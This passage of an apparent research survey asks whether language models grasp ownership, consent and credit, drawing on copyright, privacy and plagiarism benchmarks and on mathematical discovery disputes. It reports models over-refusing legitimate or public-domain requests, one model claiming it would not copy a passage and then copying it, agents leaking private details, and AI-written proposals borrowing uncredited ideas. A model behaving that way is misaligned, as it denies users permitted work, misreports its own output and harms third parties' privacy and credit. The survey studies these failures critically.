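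Scharrenberg and Sun interpret the first result as stylistic appropriation that goes beyond verbatim memory. That is hard to establish because the measures of literal overlap also rose to 1.00, and a model that recites a passage word for word will also match its style. The resemblance that remained after unlearning is better evidence, but the unlearned model answered the questions used in training while the original model received more general prompts, and that difference alone could explain some of the gap. Legal experts have also not yet checked the scores. For the question of norms, the main limit is that PSALM measures resemblance, not refusal. It can show that a safeguard against copied sentences does not prevent other kinds of borrowing, but not whether a model treats that borrowing as wrong.

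These measures take little account of attribution. PSALM checks whether a text names its source, but only as one condition of the quotation exception. Chen and colleagues exclude plagiarism, which they say needs its own benchmark.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the rules OpenAI wants its models to follow. In the October 2025 version, the assistant "must respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights" while trying to be helpful. The entry consists of that sentence and two examples, in which the assistant declines to give the full lyrics of a song that is not in the public domain or to get around a newspaper's paywall. The rule has the highest rank in the document, so neither users nor companies that build products on the model can switch it off. In another example, a company sets the model up as a library assistant that can output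 any book in full, but the assistant should still decline and offer a summary.

The entry gives no reason for the rule. Its wording sounds partly moral ("respect creators") and partly legal ("intellectual property rights"). A separate entry covers compliance with applicable law, which suggests that OpenAI sees respect for creators as more than obeying the law. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update to the document but list no changes concerning creators.

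Anthropic describes its general aims for Claude in moral terms. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), it says it wants Claude to "have good values" and avoid actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". For copying, the company has given a more legal reason. Its filing on US copyright policy (Anthropic, 2023) described "significant steps to impede people from misusing Claude" to produce infringing outputs. Anthropic says the constitution is part of Claude's training and directly shapes its behavior, but warns that Claude may not always live up to it.

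These documents explain why a model might refuse, but they don't establish what it learned. Training on a rule about creators could teach a model why authors have a claim to their work, or it could just teach the model to decline whenever the word "lyrics" appears. A refusal that depends only on the developer's instruction would not be moral in the sense used here, even if the developer had moral reasons for giving it.

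### Refusals that follow the wording

If a model refuses to reproduce a work because of the author's claim to it, it should stop refusing once the copyright has expired or the author agrees, but not when the user merely rewords the request. A model that refuses to reproduce a public-domain text, or reproduces a protected one because the request was disguised, is responding to surface cues.

There is some evidence of excessive refusal. Xu and colleagues report that vision-language models fine-tuned for copyright awareness still judged copyright status poorly and often rejected material regardless of its status, including in legitimate tasks. Without such training, LLaVA-1.5 7B refused none of 80 requests involving uncopyrighted material, but it hardly refuses anything, so this result shows little. GPT-4o's refusal rate on uncopyrighted material would be more informative, because it declined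 to repeat 91% of protected texts that carried no notice. That result would be much less impressive if GPT-4o would have declined to copy out any page of prose than if it had recognized the works. CopyGuard classes any page with a © on it as protected, so it would presumably misjudge an out-of-copyright poem in a new edition that carries a new notice.

The evidence that wording matters is stronger. In the 2024 text study, Xu and colleagues found that all six models copied more or less depending on how the request was phrased, and that GPT-4 Turbo was the most sensitive. Adding the word "copyrighted" to the request reduced GPT-4 Turbo's copying, as did a warning not to follow instructions involving copyrighted content. Repeating the warning ten times reduced copying further, although the repetitions added no information about anyone's rights. The position of a notice also mattered. GPT-4o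 refused 73% of requests when the original notice was in the text of the prompt, but only 62% when it was in the picture, the same as with no notice.

In the 2024 study, a model asked to repeat a passage replied that it could not, because the text might be copyrighted, and offered an "original story" instead. The story's overlap score with the source was above 0.8. Xu and colleagues class this as a false alarm, since the model had not done what the user asked. But if that much of the wording carried over, the model copied the passage after saying it could not.

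OpenAI's rules treat forbidden content written backwards, in code or in another language as equivalent to the content itself, but they allow exceptions in specific cases for transforming restricted material that the user has supplied. Whether GPT-4o was right to refuse 95% of translations therefore depends on what those exceptions cover. It is harder to find a principle that explains why it refused so many translations but only 8% of paraphrases.

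The refusals could still reflect a concept of ownership. People's judgments also shift with wording, and a model might understand an author's claim but be bad at noticing when one is at stake. The notice studies cannot distinguish such a model from one that has no concept of ownership. In the 2025 study, Xu and colleagues tried the same requests on uncopyrighted material, but they used LLaVA-1.5 7B, which seldom refused even when the text was protected. A better test would take a model that often refuses and give it identical prompts about two equally obscure poems in the same style, one still in copyright and one long out of it. Another test would vary consent. In one version, Tomas pastes in his own unpublished draft, marked "All Rights Reserved", says that he wrote it, and asks for a translation. In the other, Ines pastes in the same draft, says that Tomas wrote it and has refused permission,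 and asks for a translation to publish. A model that responds only to the notice would treat the two requests alike.

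## How models judge when private information may be passed on

The case of Tomas's medical treatment can be used to test whether a model has a concept of consent. Suppose his supervisor has a model write her reply to the client twice, changing only a note that says whether Tomas agreed to the disclosure or refused it. A model with a concept of consent may mention the treatment if he agreed but must leave it out if he refused.

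None of the main privacy benchmarks makes this comparison. Most describe a flow of information that the subject has not agreed to and check whether the model objects to it or prevents it. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) comes closer, with prompts that change one parameter and keep the rest fixed. But its published example changes the recipient and keeps the permission the same. Jordan has agreed to have a health condition shared, and the person asking may be a specialist, an employer or a journalist. So researchers have measured consent much less than discretion, meaning whether a model withholds information that the setting makes private.

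### Answering questions and writing the email

ConfAIde, a 2024 benchmark, tested models at four levels of difficulty. According to the summary in *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time. The benchmark relied mainly on direct questions, and its one practical application, summarizing meetings and listing follow-up tasks, had only 20 test cases.

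In *PrivacyLens*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) compared models' judgments about sharing private information with what the models shared when acting as agents. They collected 493 information flows that break a privacy norm, drawing on US regulations, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions from crowdworkers. GPT-4 turned each flow into a short story, and then into a record of an agent's work that stops just before the final step. In one case, an agent with access to John's calendar learns that he is talking to other companies about a new job, and then has to email his manager. The tested models answered 1,479 questions about whether the sharing was acceptable, one for each flow in its original, story and record versions. In a separate test, they completed the agent's final step, such as writing the email to John's manager. The result counted as a leak if a reader could infer even one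 sensitive item from it.

GPT-4 did well on the questions, but even when instructed to protect privacy, it leaked private information in 26% of the cases, and Llama 3 70B did so in 39%. Each question describes the disclosure, so the model only has to judge it, whereas to write a discreet email it must first notice the problem. The questions were also easy because the right answer was always "No," so a model that objected to every disclosure would have scored 100%. The gap between judgment and action may therefore be smaller than these results suggest. The cases were deliberately risky, so the leak rates do not estimate how often models leak private information in ordinary emails.

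Newer models have the same problem. *CI-Work*, a benchmark for workplace agents, reports violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9% for frontier models, and the agents that did their tasks better often violated more norms. Tests that stop after one message probably also miss some leaks. In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 792 scenarios in which a simulated recipient asked two ordinary follow-up questions. A second model then tried to guess the private facts. Its guesses were exactly right more often after the follow-ups than after the first message, by 6 percentage points when the models had no privacy strategy and by 8 when they were told to omit the sensitive facts, apparently because noticeable omissions invite questions.

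### Remembered details and other people's details

Many assistants now store facts about their users and draw on them in later conversations. Mireshghallah and colleagues tested how models use such facts with ten invented users, each with about 147 remembered facts and 46 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or a loan officer. The same fact could be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another. They measured completeness (the share of necessary facts that the model passed on) and violations (the share of facts that it revealed at least once where it shouldn't have).

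The violation figures need care because they accumulate. If a fact has probability *p* of slipping into a message, its chance of appearing at least once in *n* messages is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each message independently has a 0.2% chance of leaking private information, the chance of at least one leak in 200 messages is 33%. GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks and 25.1% when it did each task five times. More messages give more chances for a leak, so the 25.1% does not mean that a quarter of its messages leaked something. On the same five-run measure, GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate (15%) but also the lowest completeness (44%), while Qwen-3 32B reached 58% completeness with a 69% violation rate.

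Models usually found the right kind of information but included too much of it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the necessary financial facts, along with some it didn't need. Other leaks had nothing to do with the recipient's job, such as telling emergency room staff about a withheld bonus. When the researchers told GPT-5 to include only the minimum, it revealed fewer inappropriate facts but also fewer necessary ones. Letting a Qwen model reason before answering worked better, reducing violations with almost no loss of completeness. Later training can undo such gains. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

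In these tests, each fact concerns one user. A group photo, a contact list or meeting notes concern several people, and whoever shares them may expose others who never agreed. Hussain, Vincent and colleagues (2026) wrote 97 such scenarios for *IDP-Bench* and tested eight open-weight models from 2024, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Six of the eight recognized more than 90% of the time that the data belonged to several people, but they had more trouble naming those people. The largest model, Qwen2.5 72B, correctly listed the others affected in 61% to 64% of its answers, yet it judged the sharing inappropriate in 91% to 93%.

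Here too, "inappropriate" was always the right answer, and Hussain and colleagues considered whether models were objecting by reflex. Models judged the sharing about equally well whether or not they had identified the other people. Accuracy was 77% overall and 77% in the scenarios where the model had named everyone under all five phrasings of the question. In a small additional test on 17 scenarios written by a different model, the smallest Qwen model also called the sharing inappropriate every time, though it never recognized that the data belonged to several people. Automated checks had rejected any scenario that implied the other people's consent, so the benchmark does not test whether their consent would have changed the answer.

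### When the need is real but the asker is not entitled

*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) included cases where sharing private information was right. If sharing is always wrong in a benchmark, the results can't show whether a model judges well or simply never shares. Language models played both characters in text conversations. The holder had private information about themselves, and the asker tried to get it. The main experiments concerned bank account numbers, home addresses, and Social Security numbers or their foreign equivalents.

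The researchers varied whether the situation called for the information and whether the asker was entitled to it. Suppose a woman is shopping for a laptop online. Another shopper who asks for her home address has no use for it, and neither does a shopper who works for a courier firm but is only there to discuss laptops. Once she has bought the laptop, the shop needs her address, but its marketing team still has no right to it. She should share it only after the purchase, and only with the delivery team, which is entitled to it.

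They also varied the holder. The baseline was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which considered the situation, its character's personality, and how someone like that would act before each reply. A "rational" version listed the available actions and chose the one that best served its goal. Other versions gave the holder memories of being trusting or skeptical, or used a different model for both characters. Each version went through 36 scenarios three times, which gave 27 conversations for each of the four situations. The table shows the number of conversations, out of 27, in which the holder shared the information.

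| Holder | Not needed, asker has no role | Not needed, asker has a role elsewhere | Needed, wrong asker | Needed, right asker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (baseline) | 0 | 2 | 16 | 27 |
| Same, "rational" | 4 | 15 | 17 | 27 |
| Same, trusting | 14 | 24 | 17 | 27 |
| Same, skeptical | 0 | 3 | 12 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 5 | 6 | 12 | 27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 6 | 13 | 27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8 | 6 | 18 | 27 |

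The baseline holder was far more willing to tell the wrong person when that person genuinely needed the information. Across all seven versions, holders gave in to such askers in 105 of 189 conversations. Skepticism helped somewhat, but the skeptical holder also turned away five askers who were entitled to an answer. The "rational" holder was easier to persuade when the asker had a relevant role elsewhere. In one conversation, a consultant helping a farmer plan an irrigation system brought up grant paperwork that was not part of their task. The farmer considered asking why the consultant needed his tax number, then decided that handing it over was "the most efficient path forward".

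These counts are small, and the 27 conversations in each cell come from only nine scenarios. The activities and roles also differ between the four situations, so need and entitlement may not explain the whole pattern. The results may not reflect the model's own judgment either, since a model that plays a trusting person and gives away a bank account number may be portraying that person well. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to role-play at all, even when a university worker needed a student's bank details to pay a stipend. Because the holders were disclosing their own information, the simulation tests whether they could resist a request they should have refused, but not whether they would respect somebody else's refusal.

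### How much the wording matters

Ebead and colleagues also reworded one of the scenarios in which the wrong person asks. A billing office needs the holder's bank details to pay a refund, but a fellow student asks for them instead. The researchers stated the need plainly in one version, cited the refund regulations in another, and stressed in a third that the refund could not go out without the details. Holders gave the student their account number under all three wordings, so the leak did not depend on one persuasive phrase.

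Hussain and colleagues phrased each of their questions in five ways and found that the phrasing affected answers about the other people involved. Qwen2.5 72B named all of those people under at least one phrasing in 84 of the 97 scenarios, but under all five in only 27. The model was therefore inconsistent in identifying who was affected, though its verdict on the sharing may not have changed as often.

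Models can also give different answers to the same prompt. GPT-5's rise from 9.6% to 25.1% in the memory test came from running identical prompts five times, with different facts leaking each time. Researchers who test two wordings only once each could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the wording.

### One label for a contested norm

All these scores depend on someone's judgment of which flows are appropriate. *Say Something Else* notes, citing earlier research, that people often disagree about this. Some people would tell a landlord about a divorce, while others would consider it private. A benchmark that gives each flow one label may therefore penalize a model for answers that reflect a reasonable minority view or another country's norms. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism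 of tools that remove private details from prompts. Of the 31 papers it reviewed, more than three quarters proposed a method for every use rather than for a particular setting.

Benchmark designers mostly leave out disputed cases. Shao and colleagues kept an information flow only if at least two of three annotators considered it privacy-sensitive. The annotators agreed well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the norms were American. *IDP-Bench* and *Say Something Else* both built their scenarios from the same 493 flows, so they also reflect American norms.

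Mireshghallah and colleagues were stricter about which facts they scored. They had GPT-5 label each fact from the viewpoint of three types of people identified in privacy surveys: one who guards privacy closely, one who weighs costs and benefits, and one who is unconcerned. They scored a fact only if all three viewpoints gave the same label every time, which left an average of about 56 of a user's 147 facts unscored per task. This rule makes the violations they counted harder to dispute, although GPT-5 simulated all three viewpoints and was also one of the models tested.

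Dropping contested cases weakens the study of consent, because a person's consent or refusal ought to matter most in those cases. When custom doesn't settle whether the landlord may hear about the tenant's divorce, the tenant's own wishes should decide it.

### Informed, free, specific and revocable

A clear "yes" may not be valid consent. People usually expect valid consent to be informed, freely given, limited to what the person agreed to, and open to withdrawal. No published study appears to test all four conditions for private information, but some research is relevant to individual conditions.

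The best experiment on informed consent is in *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025), which repeated a study by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers with eight models. A customer buys an item only to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the item to charity. The clerk lies either about what the item is or about whether it earns points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they rated consent higher in that case (4.72 on a seven-point scale, against 3.68 for the lie about the item). Seven of the eight models showed the same pattern for consent, but the average difference was only a third as large (2.42 against 2.08). The models also rated consent much lower than people did in both cases. Sommers's study came out in 2020, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of it, and nobody has shown that the result carries over to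 passing on secrets.

No comparable test of free consent appears to exist. One of the conversations simulated by Ebead and colleagues would suit such a test. In it, a scammer posing as an immigration officer warns a woman that delay threatens her status, and she gives him her Social Security number. Ebead and colleagues recorded the disclosure but did not ask any model whether she had consented.

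A person who consents to one use of private information has not consented to every use. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, argue that a user who switches on a chatbot's memory and asks for health advice has not agreed to have those details included in an email to a colleague. Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma (2026), in *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)*, tested limits on detail, such as permission to name a person's country but not the state or city. Across eleven models, 62% of violations were answers that did not give the exact fact but were still too specific, such as "California" for someone from San Francisco. However, the limits were instructions in the prompt, so the test measures obedience at least as much as respect for the person's wishes.

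The same fact may be fine to share under one person's rules and not under another's, so a filter for sensitive information can't determine whether it may be passed on. In *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), which tests personal agents, a filter cut one model's oversharing from 8.8% to 0.3% but could not reduce violations of the user's own consent rules.

Models can also reveal private information after a user withdraws permission to share it. In an example from *Nothing to See Here* (2026), a user asks for a Saturday schedule to send to Sam, adds a relative's fertility appointment ("Maya IVF retrieval"), and then writes, "Actually, don't mention that one." GLM-5.2 removed the appointment from the schedule but told Sam that it would leave out the Maya IVF retrieval. GPT-5.5 wrote only that it would leave "that" off. Neither model mentioned the appointment when the user had asked for the exclusion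 from the start. Withdrawal is harder when several agents are involved. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that another agent may keep acting as if the consent still held, and that recipients may already have stored the data. It also raises the question of whose consent should count when an agent's actions affect bystanders. In the schedule example, the user withdrew their own permission, although the appointment was Maya's.

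## How models handle credit for ideas and proofs

Suppose Ines asks a model for a stronger conclusion to her report, and the model suggests an idea from an article by Tomas without mentioning him. Training on the article changed the model's parameters slightly but stored no record of which article the idea came from. The model writes by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next word and picking one, and no step in that process looks up a source. It can name Tomas only if it learned to connect his name with the idea, or if it has a search tool and finds the article.

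The model may omit Tomas's name because it learned the idea without it. It may have failed to run a search that would have found his article. Or it may be indifferent to credit and leave his name out even though the article is in its context. Only indifference is direct evidence against a moral concept of attribution. A failure to search is ambiguous because someone who cared about credit would check before presenting an idea as new, but the model may have had no search tool. Tomas is harmed in all three cases because readers credit Ines with his idea, and people object to plagiarism mostly because of that misplaced credit.

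### Overlap that experts find when they look for it

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts in language technology to check 50 research documents that AI systems had written. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a procedure from an earlier study by Si and colleagues. Four were sample proposals from that study, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that produces whole research papers.

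Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume plagiarism and look for the sources. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers point for point). A 4 meant that a large part of the method combined two or three earlier works. For every 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the score based on their replies. The earlier authors confirmed seven 5s and five 4s, or 24% of the documents. The share is 36% if it includes cases in which nobody could reach the earlier authors. The documents did not acknowledge the sources.

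Telling readers to look for overlap makes a large difference to what they find. In the earlier study, experts rated a shuffled mix of human and AI proposals without suspecting plagiarism, and they judged the AI proposals more novel. Yet two of the four sample proposals from that study are among the 12 confirmed cases. Suspicious readers notice more real borrowing, but they are also more likely to count a loose resemblance as borrowing. If 20% of documents borrow heavily, readers who notice 30% of those and wrongly flag 1% of the rest will flag about 7% of all documents. Readers who notice 90% and wrongly flag 10% of the rest will flag 26%.

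Asking the source authors should remove many false alarms, although those authors stand to gain credit. Gupta and Pruthi consider their figure a lower bound because the experts had limited time. But all 50 documents came from AI systems, so the study can't show whether models borrow more than people do. Experts who searched human proposals just as hard would presumably find some uncredited borrowing too.

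Automated checks missed the copying. The procedure for generating proposals includes a plagiarism check, in which a model searches an academic database and compares the proposal with the ten most similar papers it finds. This check discards only about 1% of proposals, and all the documents that scored 5 had passed a check of this kind. Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 published papers, and they judged the automated methods inadequate on these too. The methods included the commercial service Turnitin, which they tried on a sample of 36.

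It is unclear whether the model left out credit because it lacked information about the source, searched poorly, or gave no weight to crediting others. The procedure retrieves papers on the topic before the model proposes any ideas. If a copied paper was among them, the source was in the model's context, so a lack of information can't explain the omission. If the copied method came from training, the model may have lacked information about its source, and the later check failed to find it. The experts' scores don't distinguish these cases, but a record of the retrieved papers could.

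Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the 24% is not a reliable estimate for current systems. A repeat with newer models would be more informative if it included human proposals and kept that record. Some evidence on newer systems comes from mathematics, where missing sources are easier to establish because an earlier proof either solves the problem or doesn't.

### Automated plagiarism and the Erdős problems

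The mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that models produce "automated plagiarism", misattribution that results from how they generate text rather than from anyone's intent. Researchers have shown that models can reproduce passages from their training data word for word, and Mossel expects that they can also reproduce ideas and proofs. Since a model can't in general trace its output to the documents it came from, it presents the reproduced idea without a source.

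According to Mossel, models rarely claim a discovery outright. When asked whether a result is new, a model reports that it searched and found nothing, and the user makes the problem worse by declaring the result new. Nobody outside the company can check that claim against the training data, because the major commercial developers don't publish theirs. Mossel grants that models sometimes credit their sources correctly and that common knowledge needs no credit.

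His argument can be tested on the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left more than a thousand. Thomas Bloom catalogs them on a website, where "open" means roughly that at least one mathematician has looked online for a published solution and not found one. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia on the 700 problems that were open in December 2025. Human reviewers concluded that it had correctly addressed 13 of them.

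| What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|
| Found the first known solution | 2 |
| Found the first known solution to one part of the problem | 2 |
| Found a solution, but people later located an earlier one | 4 |
| Pointed to a solution that was already in the literature | 5 |

Nine of the 13 problems already had published solutions. The four in the third row are the most relevant to Mossel's argument. Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's reasoning logs and found no sign that it had taken these solutions directly from the literature. They add that it might still have absorbed them in training or through intermediate sources. They warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which an AI system reproduces learned material without acknowledgment.

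Half of the eight solutions that Aletheia appeared to find on its own therefore had precedents. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four as the team and outside experts traced more of the literature. This fits Mossel's account of results that pass as new until somebody finds the source. But half is probably too high as a general estimate, because these problems were still open mainly because they were obscure. Some of the solutions were so simple that an earlier author might not have thought them worth announcing.

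The existence of an earlier solution doesn't show that the model copied it. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Competition questions circulate widely online, so a solution could easily have been in the model's training data. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, but the paper's authors seem not to have known that they had solved an Erdős problem. A model could have found the answer independently. Even if the remark was in its training data, it would still have had to connect the remark with the problem.

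Mossel distinguishes reasoning from plagiarism by whether the training data contain a near-duplicate of the output. That test would count an independent rediscovery as plagiarism whenever the earlier paper happened to be in the data. A better test would compare two models whose training differs only in whether it included the source. If the first solves the problem in a share *p₁* of attempts and the second in a share *p₀*, then the share of the first model's solutions that depend on the source is

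*(p₁ − p₀) / p₁*

If a model succeeds 30% of the time when trained with the source and 6% when trained without it, four fifths of its solutions depend on the source. This experiment would be expensive and requires open training data. Mossel notes that IBM provides such data for its Granite models. He also suggests a cheaper test, comparing how well models answer questions about older results and recently derived ones.

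Other mathematical results suggest that models can do more than retrieve existing proofs. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) reports that experts had believed the conjecture for eighty years, and that the disproof used tools from algebraic number theory that mathematicians had developed for quite different purposes. The model probably had no earlier disproof to copy.

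A new result can still rely on other people's methods. Nature's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* describes the systems as mostly reusing techniques from the literature. Kevin Barreto, a coauthor of the DeepMind study who also worked on several GPT-5.2 Pro solutions to Erdős problems, stresses that the arguments in those solutions closely follow earlier human ones. Three of the solutions appear to draw on work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance. Mathematicians routinely reuse one another's methods and normally acknowledge them, so a model may give too little credit even when no earlier proof exists.

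A model that searches can also credit earlier work that people have missed. Aletheia identified the earlier solutions to five problems. In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that ten Erdős problems the website had not marked as solved already had published solutions. A model that searches well can often find a source, though Mossel is right that generation alone leaves no trail to one. Checking the proof by computer doesn't help find a source, because a valid proof need not be new, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues point out in *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

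### Disputes over unpublished work

A search can't find unpublished work. In September 2026, Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, was first observed as an odd repeating sequence in the DNA of some bacteria. About 950 Claude agents had searched a huge DNA database for new systems. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reported that the function of the system they found was still unknown.

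Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had worked at the University of Copenhagen, objected that he had studied the same system for four years. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) reported in late September that his team had often used Claude in this research and given it important findings, and that he suspected the discovery drew on them.

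In October, Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more closely than Anthropic had suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them, according to a New York Times story reprinted by The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

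None of the likely explanations shows how Claude understands credit. If the agents found the pattern independently, they had no source to name. If, contrary to Anthropic's statement, Mestre's findings had entered the training data, the agents might have used them without being able to tell where they came from. If people steered the search, they would have known whether they owed anyone credit. Anthropic published the announcement, so the company decided whom to name in it. To learn something about Claude, an investigator would need a log showing that the agents had Mestre's work in their context, used it and didn't credit him.

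Mathematicians have had similar disputes. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that after OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, specialists suggested that important ideas in them might have come from their own unpublished work. In September, OpenAI released a proof that one version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, recounts that Tristan Buckmaster had publicly described a year's work with Levent Alpöge on the same problem twelve hours before the release. Gamburd thinks the machine assembled the proof's strategy from a human research program.

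Liu observes that an AI system will not check whether somebody else is already working on a problem, so its users have to. Before testing his own agents on a result that a colleague had proved but not yet posted, he got the colleague's agreement. Some mathematicians have responded to the new risk by keeping their ideas secret until the work is complete. Gamburd fears a return to the time before academic journals, when mathematicians protected their results by hiding them.

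### Credit when the source is in view

Agents with a search tool provide better evidence about credit, because an agent that has found a source can't be unaware of it. Mossel maintains that models without such a tool often invent references, and that models with one still link their statements imperfectly to the documents they retrieve. A reference can also support a statement without crediting the right person. If Ines's model cites a textbook for Tomas's idea, a reader can verify the idea but won't learn that it was his.

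Liu describes a case in which an agent knew the original source of a theorem but cited a different one. The agent was part of Rethlas, an open-source system in which one agent writes a proof and another referees it. The system was running on GPT-5.5 and needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. Rethlas requires agents to quote the full statement of any outside result they cite, which would have meant reproducing text from the book. The agent searched the web for the theorem by the book's own numbering, found a survey that covered it, and cited the survey. But the survey left out the part of the theorem that the proof needed.

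According to Liu, the agent was avoiding a copyright problem, so indifference doesn't quite explain this omission. Ignorance and a failure to search don't explain it either. Naming a book copies nothing from it, so a more flexible citation rule would have let the agent credit the book and still respect the copyright. The case suggests that caution about ownership can work against attribution. But it is only one run, and the agent was following the system's rules rather than freely choosing whom to credit.

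Rethlas also blocks literature searches in every other round to encourage the agent to think independently. In those rounds, the agent may reinvent a known argument with no way to find out that it is known. The agent doesn't search because the designers prevented it, and a later round may correct the omission.

Gupta and Pruthi used GPT-4o to write the disguised papers because Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined requests to plagiarize. Yet Claude had also written the 36 new proposals, seven of which were among the confirmed cases. Claude could recognize plagiarism when a user asked for it outright, but it still borrowed without acknowledgment when asked for new ideas. Gupta and Pruthi mention the refusals only to explain their choice of model and do not measure how often Claude refused. Their request also involved evading detection, so Claude may have objected to the deception rather than to the missing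 credit.

None of these works is a controlled study of credit as a moral judgment. They don't include models' ratings of plagiarism cases or measure how often a model with a search tool names the originator of an idea it has used. The experiments on box lifting and the Drupal software project come closest to studying how credit is divided among several people, but neither concerns who first had an idea.

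A minimal pair could separate indifference from the other explanations for missing credit. A model would receive a folder of notes and a request to write a proposal, with no mention of credit. The central idea would appear in a note by Tomas in one version and in the user's own notes in the other. A model with a concept of attribution should name Tomas only in the first. A third version could present the idea as textbook knowledge, to detect a model that names someone for every idea. Because the source is always in the folder, ignorance or a failed search could not explain leaving Tomas out.

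### Who can receive credit

Mathematicians also disagree about whether a model can receive credit. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) reports that the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics (2026) called for transparency and for preserving established norms of attribution and human responsibility. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that thousands of mathematicians have signed the declaration and that it reserves credit for humans.

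The leading AI companies do otherwise. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts under its own name, with no human authors. Anthropic lists Claude as an author. Jin and colleagues do the same in their references, crediting the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, to "Alpöge and Claude Fable 5".

Feng and colleagues believe that only people should be authors of mathematics papers, even when the AI-generated content is entirely correct. They reason that an author must answer for the paper, including whether it credits the right people, and that only humans can do this. Their argument is about accountability, so it would hold even if the model had done most of the work. Someone who sees authorship as a reward for contributing might disagree. Gamburd notes that publishing a proof used to announce the result, identify who had contributed and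 show that somebody understood it. Nobody needed to separate these functions as long as a person who understood the proof had produced it.

If responsibility stays with people, they have to do the checking that the model didn't. Jin and colleagues examined 32,944 mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026. The share that disclosed any use of AI rose from about 5% in March to 24% in August. Over the period, 1,225 papers reported using AI to construct proofs, while only 524 reported using it for literature and references. Authors may well have searched the literature themselves, or used AI for it without saying so. But readers can learn from a disclosure only which tool produced part of a proof, not whose earlier work the proof relies on.

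## Whether the judgments change with language and legal system

Nearly everyone in the study by Darcy and colleagues objected to a man who put his own name on a forgotten author's century-old novel, although US law allowed it. French law would forbid it. A model with only legal knowledge should therefore excuse the man in the United States and condemn him in France. A model with a moral concept of attribution could call the act wrong in both countries and add that it is legal in the United States.

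A model that called every act wrong would also call this one wrong in both countries, so researchers need a case where the law is stricter than public opinion. One example is fan fiction that credits the original author, which Darcy and colleagues classed as illegal but few participants minded.

A moral judgment may still depend partly on the law, since people can reasonably think it wrong to break a fair rule that others rely on. Some philosophers tie law and morality more closely. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) contrasts natural law, on which a rule is valid only if it reflects moral principles, with legal positivism, on which a rule is valid if it comes from proper authority and procedure. A model that leaned toward natural law might be less likely to call an unjust act lawful. It is therefore safer to ask separately whether an act is lawful and whether it is wrong,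 and to compare how much each answer shifts when the country changes.

Within a single legal system, some models give different answers about whether a contract is enforceable, consensual or fair. Arbel gave them a case about deceptive contract terms. In their answers, as in lay people's, the contract was more enforceable than consensual, and more consensual than fair.

### Credit, exceptions and consent under different laws

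In the United States, anyone may print a century-old novel. The Visual Artists Rights Act gives some artists a right to be named, but only for works such as paintings, sculptures and exhibition photographs. In 2003 the Supreme Court declined to let trademark law provide that right for other works, in a case about a company that had reissued an old television series as its own.

In France, too, anyone may print the novel once its author has been dead for seventy years. But French law separates the author's right to respect for his name from the right to sell copies, and makes the right to respect perpetual and inalienable. It passes to his heirs, who could sue to have the name restored. Lawyers call this a "moral right", but it is a legal rule, and a model could learn it without representing plagiarism as morally wrong.

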